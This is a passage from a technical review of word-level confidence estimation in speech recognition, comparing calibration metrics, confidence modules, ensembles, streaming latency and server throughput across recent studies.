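$$H_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \log c_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - c_i)\,\bigr]$$

$H_{\text{base}}$ is the same sum when every word gets the same confidence, equal to the overall share of correct words. Then

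$$\mathrm{NCE} = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{conf}}}{H_{\text{base}}}$$

Perfect confidence scores have an NCE of 1, and giving every word a confidence equal to the overall accuracy has an NCE of 0. If 90 of 100 words are right, a recogniser that assigns 95% confidence to the right words and 50% to the wrong ones has an NCE of 0.64. One that assigns 99% to every word has an NCE of −0.44, worse than if it had assigned 90% to every word.

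The module did far better than the recogniser's own probabilities on medical dictation. The last column shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for detecting wrong words, where higher is better.

| | NCE | ECE | AUPR for wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's own probabilities | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Trained module | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

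(The paper's text gives the NCE with temperature scaling as 0.7, a misprint for 0.07.)

The improvement held across different recognisers. Wang and colleagues trained confidence modules for eight recognisers of medical conversations, half of them streaming, and the NCE ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. Much of the benefit came from context. Without the layer that uses neighbouring tokens, the NCE on dictation fell from 0.40 to 0.21.

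Unlike an ensemble, the module learns from the recogniser's past mistakes. If every member of an ensemble mistranscribes a drug name in the same way, their agreement hides the error, but a module trained on that mistake can flag it. The module can't correct the word, however, whereas averaging several recognisers also reduces the number of errors. Wang and colleagues did not test an ensemble of the same recogniser on the same dictation, so their results don't allow a direct comparison.

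### Cheaper scores since 2021

Later methods range from a formula with no weights at all to a second network as large as the recogniser.

| | Extra weights | Needs transcribed speech to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy score | none | no |
| Module that reads beam-search scores | about 600 | yes |
| Google's module for medical transcription | about 4 million | yes |
| Adapted Whisper, tiny version | 39 million | yes |
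| Adapted Whisper, large version | about as many as the recogniser | yes |
| Four more ensemble members | four times the recogniser | only to train the recognisers |

The simplest is a better use of probabilities that the recogniser already produces. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, replaced the probability of the top token with a measure called Tsallis entropy:

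$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\Bigl(1 - \sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\Bigr)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Tsallis entropy becomes ordinary entropy. Smaller values give more weight to unlikely tokens, and $\alpha = 1/3$ worked best. Suppose the top token has 98% and two others share the remaining 2% equally. If twenty others share it instead, the top probability doesn't change and ordinary entropy rises only from 0.11 to 0.16, but the Tsallis entropy rises from 0.64 to 2.99. A recogniser whose top probability is almost always above 90% therefore still produces a useful range of scores. Laptev and Ginsburg rescaled the entropy to a confidence between 0 and 1 and gave each word the score of its least certain token.

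On clean audiobooks, this method raised the AUPR for wrong words from 0.15 to 0.31 for a CTC recogniser. For a transducer, the improvement was up to fourfold. The method takes about as much computation as looking up the highest probability. Given only noise, the recognisers produced about 0.4 invented words a second. A threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of correct words removed 38% to 39% of the invented ones.

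Detection of wrong words seemed to improve when Laptev and Ginsburg added noise to the speech, which they attribute to the recogniser becoming less certain. But flagging words at random also gets a higher AUPR when more words are wrong, so some of the improvement comes from the higher error rate itself.

*Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* instead uses a large network, a copy of Whisper with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number per token. The copy receives the audio and the finished transcript, and rates all the tokens in one pass. On speech like the training data, the tiny version, with 39 million weights, and a conventional module with 96 million both had an NCE of 0.39. On clean audiobooks, which neither had trained on, the tiny version scored 0.43 and the module 0.25, but the module did better on Italian. The large version was best on every dataset, scoring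 0.54 on speech like the training data and 0.50 on clean audiobooks.

The large version also weakens the argument that ensembles need too much computing. It is a second network the same size as the recogniser, so it takes about as much memory as a second ensemble member, although it doesn't generate text token by token. Researchers who accept that much extra computing for a confidence score could consider using it to run another recogniser, which might correct errors as well as flag them.

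Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trained a confidence module with only about 600 weights. Its inputs are eight numbers for each token: the token's score, its rank among the alternatives, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. The rank helps because beam search sometimes keeps a token that was not the most probable one at its step. A token ranked second can't have a probability above 50%, which is too low if the rest of the sentence shows that the token was right. The module adds less than 0.1 ms per utterance.

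A version for whole words reduced the ECE on clean audiobooks from 1.67% to 0.35%. The gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin fell from 17.9 points to 8.2. But the AUROC for telling right words from wrong ones fell from 0.931 to 0.899. The new scores are therefore better for estimating how likely a word is to be right, but the old ones are better for deciding which words to check first.

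This module is also less suited to live use than its speed suggests. It needs the scores of later tokens, so it can't give a final rating for a word until the utterance ends. It also depends on beam search. Jia and Van hamme say their features are less informative when a recogniser takes the best token at each step, as Banfic and colleagues' recogniser and many fast systems do.

### Noise and unfamiliar speech

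A trained module learns how the recogniser behaves on one kind of speech, and its scores can become unreliable on another. Jia and Van hamme state that theirs fails when the mismatch is serious, for example when it is trained on clean speech and used in noise. They trained it on audiobooks and tested it on volunteers reading sentences in American English, where the recogniser got 46% of the words wrong. The module's expected calibration error (ECE) for words was 18.6%, compared with 23.8% for the plain probabilities. Its normalised cross-entropy (NCE) was −0.20, which is worse than a constant guess. After training on 20,000 utterances of the volunteers' speech, the module had an ECE of 2.3% and an NCE of 0.41.

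Whisper's own probabilities also become unreliable in heavy noise. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) mixed 400 sentences with speech-like noise at 29 levels. Calibration stayed reasonable until the noise was clearly louder than the voice. Beyond that, 10% to 20% of all tokens were wrong but had confidence above 70%.

One temperature for all tokens would also have lowered the confidence of those that were already well calibrated. Huo and colleagues therefore trained a module of 3.4 million weights to find tokens that are probably overconfident and scale only those. In the noisiest recordings, the ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.036, and the share of tokens that were wrong but above 70% confidence fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. The scores were hardly better than before at separating right tokens from wrong ones. The module was also trained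 on the same type of noise as in the test, so the results don't show how it would handle other noise, such as a busy street.

The members of an ensemble can disagree about new speech without needing examples of it first. That could be an advantage when users' recordings vary widely and none have been transcribed. The evidence from speech is still weak, because disagreement detected unfamiliar recordings no better than total uncertainty did in Malinin and Gales's tests.

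### Do confidence scores help people correct transcripts?

These scores are usually meant to show people which words to check. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann tested this use in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), with nine recognisers, including those of Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They used 90 three-minute English recordings and chose the best possible threshold for flagging words in each transcript, which a real user couldn't do. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors.

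Based on Whisper's averages, a 1,000-word transcript with 80 errors would have about 90 flagged words, of which about 43 would be real errors and 47 false alarms. The other 37 errors would not be flagged, and words missing from the transcript can't be.

They then asked 36 people to correct three German transcripts while the audio played, without pausing or replaying it. The participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% with moderate highlighting and 45% with many words highlighted. The differences were not statistically significant. People did change highlighted words more often in the moderate version, so the highlighting drew their attention. Almost as many participants preferred no highlighting as preferred the moderate version.

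Participants had no time to go back, which made the task demanding, and the transcripts were already about 94% accurate. Someone who reviews a recording later might benefit more. Kuhn and colleagues also tested the scores that the recognisers supply, and better scores might help. An AUPR of 0.61, like that of Google's medical module, would mean fewer false alarms, but a better NCE won't necessarily make correction faster. This favours ensembles in one respect, because any extra words they recognise correctly need no flag.

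### An ensemble that ran in real time

In *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020) combined three recognisers for live telephone conversations. The recognisers differed in design and size, so they were not strictly a deep ensemble. Together they had 531 million weights and ran on one Titan RTX, a powerful desktop graphics card.

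Nguyen and colleagues divided the delay into the time spent computing and the time spent waiting for more speech. The system must wait because later words can change how it interprets earlier ones. Their recogniser released a word only when all the candidate transcripts in the beam agreed on it.

| | Computing | Waiting for more speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller LSTM network | 0.10 s | 1.50 s | 5.8% |
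| Larger LSTM network | 0.13 s | 1.55 s | 5.6% |
| Transformer network | 0.19 s | 1.50 s | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.29 s | 1.50 s | 5.0% |

The ensemble needed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds more computing than a single network, and the wait for more speech was five times as long as all its computing. Its total delay was 1.79 seconds. With a rule that released words earlier, the delay fell to about one second, with an error rate of 5.5%. (The abstract pairs the one-second delay with the 5.0% error rate, but the results do not.)

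The ensemble could even be faster than one of its members at the same accuracy. It made as few errors with a delay of 0.85 seconds as the smaller LSTM network did with a delay of 1.6 seconds, because its better predictions allowed it to release words sooner.

This result contradicts the claim that ensembles require too much computation for any live recogniser. It doesn't show that they are practical for a phone or for a company with thousands of simultaneous callers, because the test used a whole graphics card for one system. Nguyen and colleagues measured only errors and delay, not calibration.

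### How much room current servers have

Servers have become much faster since then. In *Accelerating Token-and-Duration Transducer ASR Inference*, Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) optimised NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser, which has about 600 million weights, for a single H100 GPU. The optimised version transcribed 50,058 seconds of audio per second when processing 1,024 recordings at a time. The standard version transcribed 3,511.

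If five optimised members ran in turn, the GPU would transcribe about 10,000 seconds of audio per second, almost three times as much as the standard version does with one member. They would also use less energy, about 0.07 J per second of audio compared with 0.12 J. For a single recording, the optimised recogniser usually responded in less than 4 ms, so five in turn would take about 20 ms. These estimates leave out the work of combining the outputs.

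That speed applies to finished recordings. Parakeet was not designed for streaming, and when Banfic and colleagues gave it audio in chunks with a delay of 2.4 seconds, its error rate rose from 6.3% to 12.8%. A voice assistant can avoid this by sending the whole utterance once the user stops talking, but live captions have to appear while the person is still speaking.

Throughput is also a poor guide to how a busy server responds to live requests. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe* (2026) reports a speed of 3,739 times real time on an H100. When 95% of requests had to meet a 400 ms limit, however, the GPU could handle 64 requests at once but not 128. An ensemble of five might reduce this to about 13. A single network running on vLLM, a widely used serving program, handled only 8 within the same limit, so in this case better software saves more computing than an ensemble of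 five would add.

Some latency limits are too strict even for some single recognisers. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) tested whether four other recognisers could deliver 99% of final transcripts within 100 ms. Only Whisper large-v3-turbo met this limit, with up to 80 simultaneous streams on one set of recordings and 32 on another. The other three missed it even with a single stream, so any ensemble that included one of them and waited for every member would miss it too.

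Even when a server can run an ensemble in real time, its hardware may be better used to transcribe more audio. Chatterjee and colleagues found that leaving out ordinary confidence scores raised throughput by 4.3%, and they built a faster version of the decoder for users who don't need the scores. Running five recognisers instead of one would cut throughput by about 80%. For a company that pays for its servers by the hour, that loss matters more than whether the ensemble can keep up with one speaker.

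The commercial system described in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses two recognisers for finished recordings and only one for live speech. A small classifier compares the two outputs and picks one for each recording. On seven public English test sets, the average error rate was 4.35% for the pair, compared with 4.85% and 5.53% for the recognisers individually.

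The same company tested a vote among three recognisers. With one extra rule for silence, the vote met all nine of the company's accuracy and reliability requirements, while the best single recogniser met seven. When people talked over each other, a vote between two recognisers reduced the error rate from 53% to 38%. Petrocheilos and colleagues did not use this vote in their live system because they had no streaming detector that could locate overlapping speech well enough, and such speech made up only about 3% of their meetings. They never measured how much delay the vote would add.

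### Calling a second recogniser only for hard speech

The Greek system runs both recognisers on every recording before it chooses between them, so it saves no computing. To save computing, a system has to decide whether to use the second recogniser before running it.

Xue, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Invocation for Multilingual ASR*, trained a speech model for seven European languages to either transcribe a recording itself or pass it to a stronger recogniser, usually a commercial service that charges for each use. They labelled the training recordings by the model's own error rate, counting those with a rate of up to 2% as easy and those above 10% as hard. For recordings in between, the model learned to output "uncertain", and the system then decided using the model's token probabilities, their entropy and a rating of the transcript.

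| Word error rate | Audiobooks | Parliament speeches | Read sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model only | 7.86% | 12.43% | 10.76% |
| Stronger recogniser for random recordings | 6.85% | 11.78% | 7.73% |
| Stronger recogniser for selected recordings | 6.40% | 11.28% | 6.43% |
| Stronger recogniser for all recordings | 6.08% | 11.01% | 5.06% |
| Share of recordings sent on (random or selected) | 58% | 46% | 51% |

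Using about half the calls, the selective system achieved 76% to 82% of the possible improvement, compared with 46% to 57% for random selection with the same number of calls. The model's decisions were right only about 72% of the time, so even a rough estimate of difficulty can avoid many calls.

Whether the selective system is worthwhile depends on the price of the stronger recogniser. OpenAI's service alone had error rates of 6.42% on the audiobooks and 5.06% on the read sentences, which matched or beat the selective system's. If calls to the stronger recogniser are cheap, using it for everything is simpler.

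As in any cascade, hard recordings pass through both models in turn and take longer. Xue and colleagues tested finished recordings and did not measure this delay. If their system ran live, about half of the utterances would need both models, and a user in a noisy room might experience the delay almost every time.
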